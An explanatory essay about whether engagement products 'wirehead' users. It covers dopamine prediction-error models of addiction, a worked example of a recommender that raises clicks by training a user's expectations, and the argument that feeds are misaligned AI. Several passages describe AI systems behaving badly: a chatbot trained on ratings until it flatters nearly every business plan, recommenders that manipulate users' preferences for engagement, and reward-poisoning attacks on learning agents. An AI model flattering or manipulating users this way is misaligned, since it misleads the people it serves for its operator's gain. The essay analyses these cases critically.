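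A user's trained behaviour counts as wireheading only if her felt reward has stopped tracking what it normally tracks. Another party must have caused this and must gain from it. Her behaviour must also now follow the reward signal, even when following it no longer gets her what it used to track. Together these conditions describe *induced wireheading*, in which one agent wireheads another for its own benefit.

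"What it normally tracks" is ambiguous, because a reward can track several things at once. Sweetness tracks sugar, sugar supplies energy, and energy helped our ancestors survive. If the standard is survival, then novels, music and sex with contraception all count as wireheading, and the word stops being useful. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem for machines because a machine has a designer, and tampering breaks conditions that the designer relies on. People have no designer, so the best substitute is whatever the person herself relies on the reward to judge. Someone who posts a picture may rely on the likes to judge whether people enjoyed it, whereas someone laughing at a comedian usually isn't relying on the laugh to judge anything.

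### Timed rewards and exaggerated ones

By this standard, the people RaCaS steered towards one button were trained but not wireheaded, because they could spend all the money they won. The program misled them only about how often the other button paid.

Exaggerated stimuli come closer to wireheading. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, and the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call the rod a *supernormal stimulus*. The chick's preference works well in a nest, where the only red, pointed thing is a parent's bill. The rod exploits a flaw in that preference without altering the chick, so in AI terms this is gaming rather than wireheading.

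Saccharin does much the same to the human tongue, since it tastes sweet but supplies no energy. But someone who orders a diet cola usually wants the sweetness without the sugar, so she isn't relying on the taste to find food. Even if she were, it might do her no harm. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) borrows a distinction from psychiatry between malfunction and harm. A system can malfunction without hurting anyone, as in synaesthesia, where people might see colours when they hear music. It can also do great harm while working normally, and Redish's example is tribal war. Calling something wireheading therefore doesn't settle whether it is bad.

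A feed can carry exaggerated stimuli too. Suppose a clip is captioned "wait for the end" and nothing happens at the end. The viewer's curiosity is normally a signal that there is something worth seeing, but here the caption has produced it when there is nothing. After enough of these clips she should learn to ignore the caption, and then her behaviour stops following the signal. If she keeps watching, the clip meets all the conditions for wireheading on a very small scale.

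### Drugs and an error that learning can't remove

Drugs can act on the learning signal itself. Dopamine is a chemical that carries messages between brain cells. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in a 1990s study of macaques behaved much like a prediction error. They fired more when a reward came unexpectedly, less when an expected reward failed to come, and at their usual rate when a fully expected reward came.

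Many addictive drugs raise dopamine by their chemistry, however well the user predicted the dose. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, worked out in 2004 what this would do to someone who learns from prediction errors. If we leave out delays and later rewards, his prediction error for a drug is

$$\delta = \max\{\,r - V + D,\;\; D\,\}$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward from the drug, $V$ is the value the user has learned to expect, and $D$ is the extra dopamine. For a natural reward there is no $D$, and the usual error $r - V$ shrinks to nothing once $V$ reaches $r$. For a drug, the error never falls below $D$, so every dose raises the learned value a little more.

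The table tracks a funny clip and a drug that both give an ordinary reward of 1. It uses the learning rate of 0.3 from the earlier example and $D = 0.025$, the value in one of Redish's simulations.

| Times received | Learned value of the clip | Learned value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 11 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 111 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 411 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

For the first dozen or so doses, the clip's value and the drug's value are almost impossible to tell apart. After that, the clip's value stays at what the clip delivers, while the drug's value keeps climbing even though each dose delivers no more than before. A prediction error should be zero when nothing surprising has happened, but with the drug it can't be, so the error doesn't track surprise.

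Because the body adapts to drugs, Redish did not believe the value really rises forever. When he made dopamine 1% less effective with each dose, the values stayed finite and his simulated users behaved in much the same way. In both versions, a large enough alternative reward could still draw them away from the drug, but the more of the drug they had taken, the larger that reward had to be. Higher prices also reduced their use, but only about half as steeply as for natural rewards.

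An unpredictable feed doesn't do the same thing, even though a viewer who can't predict the next clip never stops having prediction errors. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) reports that rats respond more strongly to a cue that only sometimes means food than to one that always does. One explanation it lists is that uncertainty keeps signalling that there is more to learn, which keeps dopamine high. But errors from an unpredictable reward go in both directions. Suppose one clip in five is good, a good clip is worth 1 and a dud is worth 0. If the viewer values a swipe at 0.2, a good clip gives an error of 0.8 and a dud gives −0.2. The average error is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0, so on average the value doesn't change.

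This cancelling depends on duds counting as much as hits. Redish notes that dopamine neurons react far less to a missing reward than to a surprising one. If duds counted half as much, the value the viewer places on a swipe would level off at about 0.33, which is too high. In a later model by Redish and colleagues, gamblers can overvalue a bet for another reason. A win raises the value of the situation, but after a loss the gambler decides that he was in a different situation, such as at the wrong machine or on the wrong evening, so the loss doesn't lower the value he learned from winning.

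So the equation captures a real difference between a drug and an unpredictable reward, but it doesn't show that only drugs can distort learning. *Disordered gambling*, a review of gambling as an addiction, calls the 2004 model appealing but similarly objects that it gives drugs a unique power to addict, when comparable learning about cues seems to occur in gambling.

### Testing the model on rats

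Redish's model predicts that *blocking* should not occur when the reward is a drug, and experimenters can test this. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then switches on a light together with the tone. The rat learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and there is no error left to learn from. This is blocking. If a drug always produces an error, the rat should learn about the light as well.

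Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found that rats did show blocking, contrary to Redish's model. Another of the model's predictions failed in 2010, when Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. Under the model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value, since even a small dose adds value, but the rats' behaviour didn't fit this prediction.

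In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) thought that cocaine had been a poor test because it slows the removal of dopamine but also quietens the neurons that release it, whereas nicotine strengthens the short bursts that are thought to carry the prediction error. They ran the experiment on 134 rats, giving some food pellets and others nicotine infusions. For ten days one cue came either with the reward or apart from it, and for four more days a new cue came with the reward. Then the rats could press a lever that only switched on the new cue. The table shows the share of their presses on this lever, where 50% would mean no preference for it.

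| Reward | New cue was the only predictor | An old cue already predicted the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 69% | 59% |
| Nicotine | 55% | 57% |

The gap in the food row is blocking, and Jaffe and colleagues take the lack of a gap in the nicotine row to mean that nicotine escapes it. But the 55% comes from rats that had no old cue to interfere with learning, and even their interest in the new cue wasn't reliably above chance. If the rats in both groups learned almost nothing about the new cue from nicotine, there was no learning to block.

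The better evidence comes from the quarter of the rats that had worked hardest for the old nicotine cue. They made 74% of their presses on the new cue's lever, compared with 50% among the quarter that had worked least. Redish says his model predicts this, because he thinks only some animals and some people come to overvalue a drug. But the hardest-working quarter was only seven rats, and the active lever was on the same side in both tests, so a rat that preferred that side would have scored high twice. Rats chosen in the same way from the food group showed no such pattern, which counts against this explanation, though that group had only eight rats.

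Restricting the model to a minority of animals is reasonable, since most people who try a drug don't become addicted to it. But it makes the model harder to refute, because any rat that shows blocking can be classed as not addicted. Redish says it is still unknown whether the rats that overvalue cocaine on other tests are the same ones that fail to show blocking. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) proposes an alternative that keeps Redish's extra dopamine but measures rewards against a baseline that rises with long use. This lets it account for blocking by cocaine.

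Even the evidence that rats prize cocaine is less solid than it looks. When the number of lever presses required doubles after each reward, from one to two, four and eight, rats will press more times for a dose of cocaine than for water sweetened with saccharin. But when given a choice between the two, most take the saccharin. Redish suggests that the two tests engage different decision systems in the brain, which value cocaine differently. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* offers the simpler explanation that cocaine, a stimulant, makes rats press levers more when they have a lot of it in their blood. When the experimenters made rats wait ten minutes after each reward, so that the stimulant effect wore off, the number of times they would press for cocaine fell to about the number for sweet water.

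But the case for calling drugs wireheading doesn't depend on the 2004 equation. Heroin acts on receptors that signal pleasure in mammals, and those receptors didn't evolve to respond to heroin. Redish's model adds an account of how such a signal could come to control a person's choices. The experiments provide rather thin support for that account in a minority of users.

### Wanting without liking

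The signal that trains a person need not feel good. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson showed this by watching the faces of rats, which react visibly to pleasant and nasty tastes. As Redish recounts, changing the rats' dopamine changed how strongly a reward reinforced their behaviour but not how much they seemed to enjoy it. Changing their opioids, another group of brain chemicals, affected the signs of enjoyment. Berridge and Robinson call the pull towards a reward *wanting* and the pleasure of having it *liking*. In an extreme example described by Heck and colleagues, mice that cannot make dopamine will starve with tasty food all around them, but if someone helps them to eat, they take normal amounts and still prefer sugar.

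Wanting can also attach to a cue. In a common experiment, a lever slides into a rat's cage a few seconds before food drops into a dish. Some rats go to the dish and wait. Others sniff or gnaw the lever, though this doesn't bring the food, and they tend to carry on after the food has become less appetising or stopped coming. Heck and colleagues compare the lever to the sound of a phone notification, which can produce an almost automatic urge to check the phone.

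A woman scrolls for an hour and says afterwards that she didn't enjoy it. One explanation is that when her phone buzzes, she feels an urge to look that no longer predicts whether she will like what she finds. If she relies on such urges to judge what she would enjoy, she is acting on a signal that has lost its normal connection to enjoyment.

She might also be scrolling out of habit, reaching for the phone because she always does at that hour. She feels no particular urge and isn't following a reward signal, so "wireheading" is the wrong word even if the company trained the habit. Or she may be scrolling to put off thinking about work, which brings some relief though she wouldn't call it enjoyment. One rough way to separate wanting from habit would be to leave the phone buzzing in another room. If she wants it, she will probably fetch it, while a habit that depends on having it in her hand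 should mostly lapse.

Studies of social media haven't settled which explanation is more common. *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives* found that users rated entertainment, passing the time and keeping up relationships as their main reasons for using these sites, but that other motives also helped predict how much they used them and how problematic their use was. We would expect this if people's behaviour partly followed something other than what they enjoy, but also if people don't like to admit to a fear of missing out. *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward* applies the distinction between wanting and liking directly to social networking sites, and acknowledges that whether anyone can be addicted to them remains controversial.

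People also don't have to act on a strong urge. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, accept that people have little direct control over their dopamine system but argue that they may still control how it affects their actions. They compare this to perception, since people can do little to change how things look to them but can decide how to act on what they see. So even with drugs, whether someone's behaviour follows a signal is a matter of degree.

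### Doing it to oneself

Everitt and colleagues list several ways humans tamper with their own rewards. They count brain electrodes and hedonic drugs as changes to a person's reward function. They class virtual reality as input tampering, because people build headsets partly to make their own reward functions register more interesting surroundings than the real ones. A headset works entirely through the eyes and ears, so on this account a reward signal can stop matching what it normally tracks without any electrode or drug.

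Someone who tampers with her own reward is also the one harmed if she overdoes it. A woman who puts on a headset to fly over the Alps for half an hour knows she isn't there, and when she gets hungry or bored she has good reason to take it off. If the headset's maker earns money for each hour she wears it, the maker gains from the fourth hour whether or not she does. The maker then has a reason to make the headset harder to take off, which she never had. So it matters who benefits in the induced case, even if what happens in her brain is the same.

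Many cases are mixed. Smoking looks self-administered because the smoker buys and lights his own cigarettes, but the manufacturer decided how much nicotine they deliver. It makes sense to ask who controls the feature that separates the signal from what it tracks. For the smoker that is mostly the manufacturer, and for someone who grows his own tobacco it is mostly himself. An app could also meet the conditions without anyone planning it, if a company keeps whichever version people use most without knowing why it works.

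### Are the rewards fake?

Defenders of engagement products can reply that the rewards are real. When forty gardeners like a user's picture of tomatoes, they do approve of it, and approval is worth having. Amusement is also valuable, and people paid to see comedians long before there were phones. On this view, an app that delivers likes and laughs is no more wireheading its users than a theatre is wireheading its audience.

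This seems right for entertainment. A viewer who laughs at a dropped wedding cake only wanted to be amused, and she was. If she watches far too much, her complaint is about lost sleep or time, and calling her habit wireheading adds nothing.

Likes are harder to classify, because the count can mislead even when every like is sincere. Suppose a platform shows the poster's picture of tomatoes to 400 people and 40 like it. It then shows her next picture to 4,000 people, and 40 like that one too. She sees the same number both times, although one viewer in ten enjoyed the first picture and only one in a hundred enjoyed the second. If she uses the count to judge how well people like her pictures, the platform has made it an unreliable measure. But if she was just glad that 40 people enjoyed her tomatoes, the count still measures what she cares about.

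Likes most clearly meet the conditions in the meme experiment by Lindström and colleagues. The researchers made up the likes, so the numbers did not reflect anyone's opinion. Participants who took them for real approval were following a meaningless signal, and the researchers gained data from their responses. The similar pattern on Instagram, where the likes were real, is evidence of learning from rewards but is not by itself evidence of wireheading.

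### Which products qualify

| Product | Has the reward come apart from what people rely on it for? | Who causes this and gains? | Does behaviour follow the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Probably, for some smokers | The manufacturer | Yes, in dependent smokers |
| Slot machine | Partly | The casino | Yes, in problem gamblers |
| Feed of funny clips | Mostly not | | Often, but so does anyone's who likes comedy |
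| Likes from other users | Only if the platform distorts the count | The platform, in that case | Somewhat |
| Invented likes | Yes | Whoever invents them | Somewhat, in one experiment |
| Flattering chatbot | Yes, for users who want an honest opinion | The company, perhaps by accident | Unclear |

The slot machine is a mixed case because the money it pays out is real but its near misses are misleading. A near miss is a reliable sign of improvement for someone learning darts, but it means nothing on a machine with random results. The simulated gamblers in Redish's later model were especially susceptible to near misses. A feed resembles a slot machine in its unpredictable timing, but that alone doesn't make either one a case of wireheading.

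Among engagement products, the case for wireheading is stronger for the flattering chatbot than for the feed. A man may rely on a chatbot's praise to judge whether his business plan is any good. If the company has trained the chatbot on ratings until it praises nearly every plan, the praise still pleases him but no longer helps him judge the plan. The company gains if he gives a thumbs-up or comes back the next day. Calling this wireheading still requires evidence that the praise guides his behaviour, for example that he puts money into a plan he would otherwise have dropped, or stops asking the friend who used to find the mistakes.

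## How the two processes combine: a worked example

If the man with the business plan comes back for more praise, the company gets another day of ratings from him. The praise has trained him to return, which raises the chatbot's reward. Here one learning process sits inside another. In the inner loop, a person updates $V$, the value she expects from opening an app, after each reward she feels. In the outer loop, the product chooses what to show her to get clicks, which depend on $V$ because she has to open the app before she can click on anything. A system can therefore influence the source of its reward by training its user.

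### Two days with one app

Suppose an app shows our viewer one clip a day. She opens it on day one whatever happens, and on day two with probability $V$, which starts at 0.4. After the first clip she updates $V$ by the learning rule, with a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.5. The app has two clips:

| Clip | Felt reward | Expected clicks | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful: how to descale a kettle | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 |
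| Gripping: two neighbours fight over a hedge | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The hedge clip gets slightly fewer clicks, perhaps because she watches it to the end without tapping any links. On day two the app always shows the kettle clip, so the choice on day one can affect day two only through $V$.

An optimiser that counts one day's clicks picks the kettle clip, since 0.9 is more than 0.8. The clip is as rewarding as she expected, so $V$ stays at 0.4. The hedge clip would raise it to 0.4 + 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.7. An optimiser that counts both days therefore compares

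$$\text{kettle first: } 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 1.26 \qquad \text{hedge first: } 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 1.43$$

and picks the hedge clip. It gives up 0.1 clicks on day one to gain 0.27 on day two.

Her total expected benefit falls from 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 to 0 + 0.7 = 0.7. But her expected felt reward over the two days more than doubles, from 0.56 to 1.28. Clicks, return visits and enjoyment all increase, so an operator who treats any of these as a sign of satisfaction would call the change an improvement.

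The loss depends on assuming that the hedge clip does her no good. If it benefited her by more than 0.7, she would gain overall, because it would also bring her back for the kettle clip. A teacher who opens a dry course with an entertaining lesson relies on the same arithmetic.

The result also depends on the learning rate. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the hedge clip raises $V$ only to 0.43, which brings in 0.027 extra clicks on day two, less than the 0.1 lost on day one. But a slow learner also unlearns slowly, so if the app showed only kettle clips for the next thirty days, that single hedge clip would still bring in about 0.6 extra clicks over the month. Training a slow learner may therefore be worthwhile only for a system that optimizes clicks over a long period.

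Raising $V$ also raises the standard for the next clip. On day two the viewer expects 0.7, but the kettle clip gives her 0.4, so she leaves disappointed and $V$ drops to 0.55. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, simulated a user whose tastes move towards content that turns out better than expected and away from content that turns out worse. A recommender that always showed her the item with the highest predicted rating strengthened her taste for it until her expectations caught up. A small disappointment then started a decline that ended in boredom, and the cycle later began again with another item. Curmei and colleagues did not test this on platform data, and they know of no such cycle in psychology, so it may only be a product of their equations.

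### Changing one part at a time

If our viewer doesn't learn ($\alpha = 0$), the hedge clip yields only 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.16 clicks, and the two-day optimiser drops it. The optimiser therefore exploits user tampering by Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, because it would choose differently if it couldn't change the viewer.

A product can also train her without counting as an exploiter on this test. Suppose the hedge clip earned 0.95 clicks on day one. Even the one-day optimiser would then choose it, and with $\alpha = 0$ it would still come out ahead, by 1.31 to 1.26. Her $V$ would rise to 0.7 and her benefit would halve, as before, but as a side effect of a choice the system would have made anyway.

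Suppose that on day one the app can add a misleading button to the kettle clip that looks as if it closes the clip but counts as a click. Expected clicks rise to 1.0 while her felt reward stays at 0.4. The total is 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.36, which beats the 1.26 from the honest version. The app has corrupted its measure of interest without training anyone, and because the gain comes on day one, the one-day optimiser would choose the button too. But if the button annoyed her enough to cut her felt reward to 0.2, $V$ would fall to 0.3 and the total to 1.27, only 0.01 more than the honest version.

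Something similar has happened with real search engines. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a case in which poor results sharply increased the number of different queries per user, because people had to search more often to find what they wanted. A company that measured success by the number of queries would have rewarded poor results. Users do eventually learn from such results, however. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse in an experiment, users gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

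Finally, designers could skip the optimiser and write a rule that shows everyone the hedge clip on day one. Our viewer's $V$ would still rise from 0.4 to 0.7, though nothing in the product had learned anything, and even if the app didn't count clicks.

### Which products run which loop

The variants fit into a table according to whether the product learns from use and whether the person learns from the product's rewards. Each cell gives a version of the example and a type of product that resembles it.

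| | The person's habits change | The person's habits stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The product learns from use** | The optimiser picks the hedge clip: a short-video feed | The optimiser adds the misleading button: a travel-booking site, for occasional customers |
| **The product stays the same** | Designers hard-code the hedge clip: a slot machine with fixed odds | Designers hard-code the kettle clip: an online tax form |

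The example includes the travel site because the company and its customers learn at such different speeds. Booking.com runs more than 25,000 experiments a year, but someone who books one holiday a year gets very few rewards to learn from. A consultant who books a hotel every week could form a habit, so for her the site would belong in the same category as the feed.

Both loops can run in a feed without either driving the other. They combine as they do in the example only if the product is rewarded for the habit. Some products estimate something close to $V$. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists, among the system's predictions, how likely a person is to open the app after receiving a notification. Predicting a visit doesn't require changing anyone's habits, but such a prediction would be useful for raising $V$.

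### Learned policies

The two-day optimiser could be a trained recommender, a company that runs tests, or a team of designers. Recommenders that optimise far ahead are the least common of these. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) states that large recommenders commonly learn to predict immediate feedback and that reinforcement learning at this scale "remains scarce".

Their own system, developed at Pinterest, maximises reward over a whole session. They trained it on simulated users, built from an existing model that predicts people's reactions, and tested it on a video platform, where it raised the number of videos people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. But a session ends when the person leaves, so the system gets no reward for making her more likely to return tomorrow. In the terms of the example, it is still a one-day optimiser, although it can give up a click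 now for a better one five minutes later.

Kuaishou has gone further by training a recommender on the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator (*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, 2025). In a test on a fifth of the users of its short-video feed, the recommender raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper calls even a gain of that size highly significant for such a large app. In the worked example, by comparison, one clip raises the chance of a return visit by 75%. The Kuaishou result doesn't show whether the extra visits came from new habits or from better recommendations.

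### A/B testing as a slow optimiser

A company can make the same choice as the two-day optimiser without using one. In an *A/B test*, it randomly gives each user one of two versions of a product, then keeps the version that does better on some measure. Suppose a manager tests the two clips against each other as the opening clip. The kettle clip wins a one-day test by 0.9 clicks to 0.8, but the hedge clip wins a two-day test by 1.43 to 1.26. The manager doesn't need to know about $V$, and the software in each version doesn't need to account for anything beyond the next click.

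Kuaishou, for example, judged the clip-by-clip recommender in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* partly by how many users it retained over seven days.

Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. That is much more selection than one choice a month between two versions of a recommender. But a company spreads its tests over many features, so it doesn't refine a single strategy thousands of times, as a learning algorithm can.

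Most of these tests last between three days and three months, while the companies care about results over a quarter or a year. They therefore extrapolate, usually from the short-run effect on the outcome they want or on measures thought to predict it. At Pinterest, the experiments in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) ran for three to four weeks and counted "successful sessions", partly because these correlate with how many days people use the app. Such a correlation can be misleading, because people with more free time may have more successful sessions and also use the app on more days, without one causing the other.

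Netflix has also optimised how it chooses which product changes to launch. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how its researchers used 123 past tests to estimate the gains that different rules would have produced. The company then adopted a new measure and computed it for 257 tests. This adds another loop, in which people adjust the rule that selects product changes.

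The experts at the workshop largely agreed that an effect seldom changes sign between a short test and the long run. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. If that holds generally, cases like the hedge clip, which loses on day one and wins later, should be unusual. But a habit-forming feature that wins from the start would also pass a short test. Sigerson and colleagues also warn that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop, and that companies tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large.

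### Designers and fixed rules

Designers supply many of the features that companies test. Pinterest, for example, tried badging, which puts a marker on an app's icon when something new is waiting. Badging raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but the gain shrank to 2.5% in an experiment that lasted over a year. The remaining 2.5% may not reflect a habit, since the badge was still there to remind people. To test for a habit, the company could have removed the badge and checked whether people kept coming back.

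A designer's fixed rule should also be less effective at training a learner than a system that adapts to what the learner has picked up so far. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied this with artificial learners in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. In their running example, an agent moves along a row of five squares and earns a reward at the right-hand end. An attacker alters the rewards until the agent learns to keep moving into the wall when it is at the far left. An attacker with a fixed rule can need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of situations the agent might be in. An attacker that adapts to what the agent has learned can, under certain conditions, need far fewer. But this adaptive attacker can read the agent's table of values directly, whereas a feed has to infer what a person has learned from what she does. Zhang and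 colleagues add that the same mathematics describes a teacher who sets rewards to help a pupil learn faster.

### When looking further ahead favours the user

An optimiser that looks further ahead can also treat people better. Suppose the app has a clickbait clip that earns 1.0 clicks and gives the user a felt reward of 0. The one-day optimiser picks this clip. But showing it cuts $V$ to 0.2, so the two-day total is 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 clicks. The kettle clip's total is higher, so the two-day optimiser goes back to it.

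Companies have seen this pattern in long experiments, several of which Sigerson and colleagues collect:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality checks, including one against clickbait, for a random group | More activity by most measures after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
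| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |

Google measured the user's side of the loop most directly. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how the ads people see affect their willingness to click on later ones. In one method, they gave two groups different ads for months, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the groups had seen before. To follow the change as it happened, they compared people who had been getting a new treatment since the start with people who got it for only one day. Both groups saw the same kind of ads that day, so any difference in clicking came from what the long-term group had learned.

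People's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. The learning rule predicts this shape. If every ad gives the same felt reward $r$, each update closes a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining gap, so after $n$ ads

$$V_n = r + (V_0 - r)(1-\alpha)^n$$

The curves are averages over many people, so they don't show that each person learned this way. But *Focus on the Long-Term*, the source of that account, found that the change depended on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked, as we would expect if they were learning from experience.

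Google then used these results to choose its ads. In 2011 it changed its ranking to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. Its researchers say this was good for both users and the business. This is a real case of a company optimising with its users' learning in mind. Like the chess channel's lessons for beginners, it looks like user tampering by Kasirzadeh and Evans's standard, even though people saw fewer ads as a result.

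In these cases, measuring over a longer period counted against content that probably disappointed people, such as clickbait and poor ads. The hedge clip is different because she enjoys it but gains nothing from it. In a longer test, her extra visits would count in the clip's favour, and the click data would not show that her benefit had halved.

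## Which framing the arguments about AI behaviour need

An app that picks the hedge clip over the kettle clip looks like a small case of AI gone wrong, because it gets more clicks by choosing the clip that does half as much good. This criticism holds even if the viewer forms no habit. The misleading close button also raised clicks without helping her, and she learned nothing from it. Arguments about AI risk often cite feeds, flattery and addiction together, although each argument relies on a different part of the interaction between a person and an app.

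### Feeds as AI that is already misaligned

An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues something other than what people want it to achieve. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once wrote that "algorithmic feeds are the first at-scale misaligned AIs", a remark that the newsletter jasmi.news calls prophetic. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A feed chooses posts to maximise a measure of engagement.
2. The feed ought to do something else, such as show people what they value.
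3. The posts that maximise engagement are often not the ones people value.
4. A system that pursues its measure at the expense of what it ought to do is misaligned.

Russell defends a stronger version, which adds a premise:

5. The feed has learned to change people so that they engage more.

The weaker version needs the reward source framing only in the loose sense that a user's behaviour supplies the product's reward. It can hold even if ten years on the app don't change her. Suppose she can't resist replying to strangers who are wrong about vaccines, and always wishes afterwards that she hadn't seen the post. The feed counts each reply as engagement and shows her more of these posts. This serves her badly, even though she already liked arguing before she joined.

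Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes this gap as one between the behaviour algorithms predict and the goals those predictions should serve. One cause she gives is that algorithms model quick reactions better than considered judgement, which could happen even if users never changed. Another is a feedback loop between what users do and what the algorithm learns, which is closer to Russell's version.

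Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) looked for the gap on X. Their paper, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, treats the feed as a problem of value alignment, a framing researchers more often apply to chatbots. A browser extension collected posts from each participant's "For You" feed, and a language model rated how strongly each post expressed nineteen basic values, such as caring, tradition and pleasure. In the second of two experiments, participants used sliders to choose which values they wanted more or less of, and a program re-ranked the posts to match.

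For the 47 people who could move all nineteen sliders, the researchers compared the new order with X's own, using a measure called Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of posts in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The average was 0.06, so the two rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see.

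That claim is stronger than the number supports. A ranking by values ignores whether a post is true, comes from a friend, or concerns a subject the reader cares about, so it could differ greatly from X's ranking even if X served people well. An alphabetical ranking would probably also have scored near zero. Participants were asked which feed matched their sliders, not which they would rather read, and they chose correctly 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All the posts came from X's feed, so the study can't show what the algorithm had left out.

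A later study has a better comparison. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values, then examined both their "For You" feeds and their "Following" feeds, which contain posts from accounts they had chosen. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people often engaging with posts that anger them, which the algorithm treats as interest. Some of the mismatch may instead arise because people tend to follow those they agree with, so any feed that included strangers might match their values less.

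Besides asking people about their values, researchers can find a gap by comparing what people say they prefer with what their behaviour suggests they prefer. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) does this with young adults. Researchers still need a reason to trust the stated preferences, because people may say they want more serious news than they really do.

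The premise about what a feed ought to do is harder to defend. *Social media feeds misaligned when viewed through AI safety* presents the 2025 study as evidence that X's feed is misaligned with its users' values. In the discussion, a reader asks whether the alignment programme only ever aimed to align AI with its corporate controllers. By that standard the feed may be aligned, because companies, as the Knight First Amendment Institute points out, tune their feeds to capture attention they can sell to advertisers.

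A feed can therefore be misaligned with its users and aligned with its owner. That makes it a good precedent for the worry that companies will deploy systems that serve their users badly. Critics who worry instead that engineers won't be able to make an AI do what they intend need a case in which the operator lost out too. Facebook's experiment with fewer quality checks comes closer, because activity was up after a month but down after two years.

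### Has the feed learned to change people?

Russell's version needs more evidence. In *What is AI?*, a 2022 World Economic Forum interview, he says that the way to maximise clicks is to send people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else", someone more likely to click in future. He adds that the algorithms have learned this "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built", a qualification that people who repeat the claim tend to drop. Asked whether algorithms are destroying society, he says that we don't know, because the companies keep the relevant data to themselves.

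CITRIS, a University of California research institute, summarises one such study, by Micah Carroll, Russell and others, as showing that certain recommenders try to manipulate people's preferences, beliefs and mood. The experiments used simulated users, so they have the same limits as Kasirzadeh and Evans's polarising recommender.

There is some evidence that companies have used suitable training methods. In the forum discussion *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, one commenter notes that Facebook experimented with deep reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. The commenter infers at least short-term planning, since a simpler method would have been enough to get immediate clicks. If so, the system received credit for later reward. This doesn't show that the notifications changed anyone's preferences, or that Facebook gained from any such change.

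A study of single posts couldn't settle the question either. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) observes that a feed also controls how often and in what order people see posts, and that a series of posts can cause concern even when each one is acceptable. Russell's "chain of content" claim concerns a sequence, so researchers testing it would need to vary the sequence and follow the same people over time.

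The evidence for the weaker version can count against the stronger one. Russell remarks that one way to satisfy people's preferences is to change those preferences until they are already satisfied. If X's feed had moved its users' values towards the posts it serves, a survey would have found the two in close agreement, but the Stanford study found a mismatch. So if the feed is changing people, it hasn't yet brought the values they report into line with its posts. It might still have changed something else, such as how easily they get angry.

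Russell also sees a moral difficulty in his own version. People whose views a feed has changed don't usually resent it, since they believe their new views are correct. A rule against changing preferences wouldn't work, because reading the *Financial Times* changes them too. Anyone who calls the feed misaligned *because* it changes people therefore has to say which changes are bad. The weaker version avoids this difficulty, since it compares the feed with what people value now.

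Neither version needs anyone to be addicted. Proof that half of a feed's users check it compulsively would not be enough to establish either one, because a plain list of friends' posts in date order might be just as addictive, though it maximises nothing. A language course that trains its students to practise every day may be doing what both they and its makers want. The trained learner framing fits both cases, but neither has a gap between a measure and a task. Someone who opens X once a week, with no habit, can still find it full of posts chosen for the replies they will provoke.

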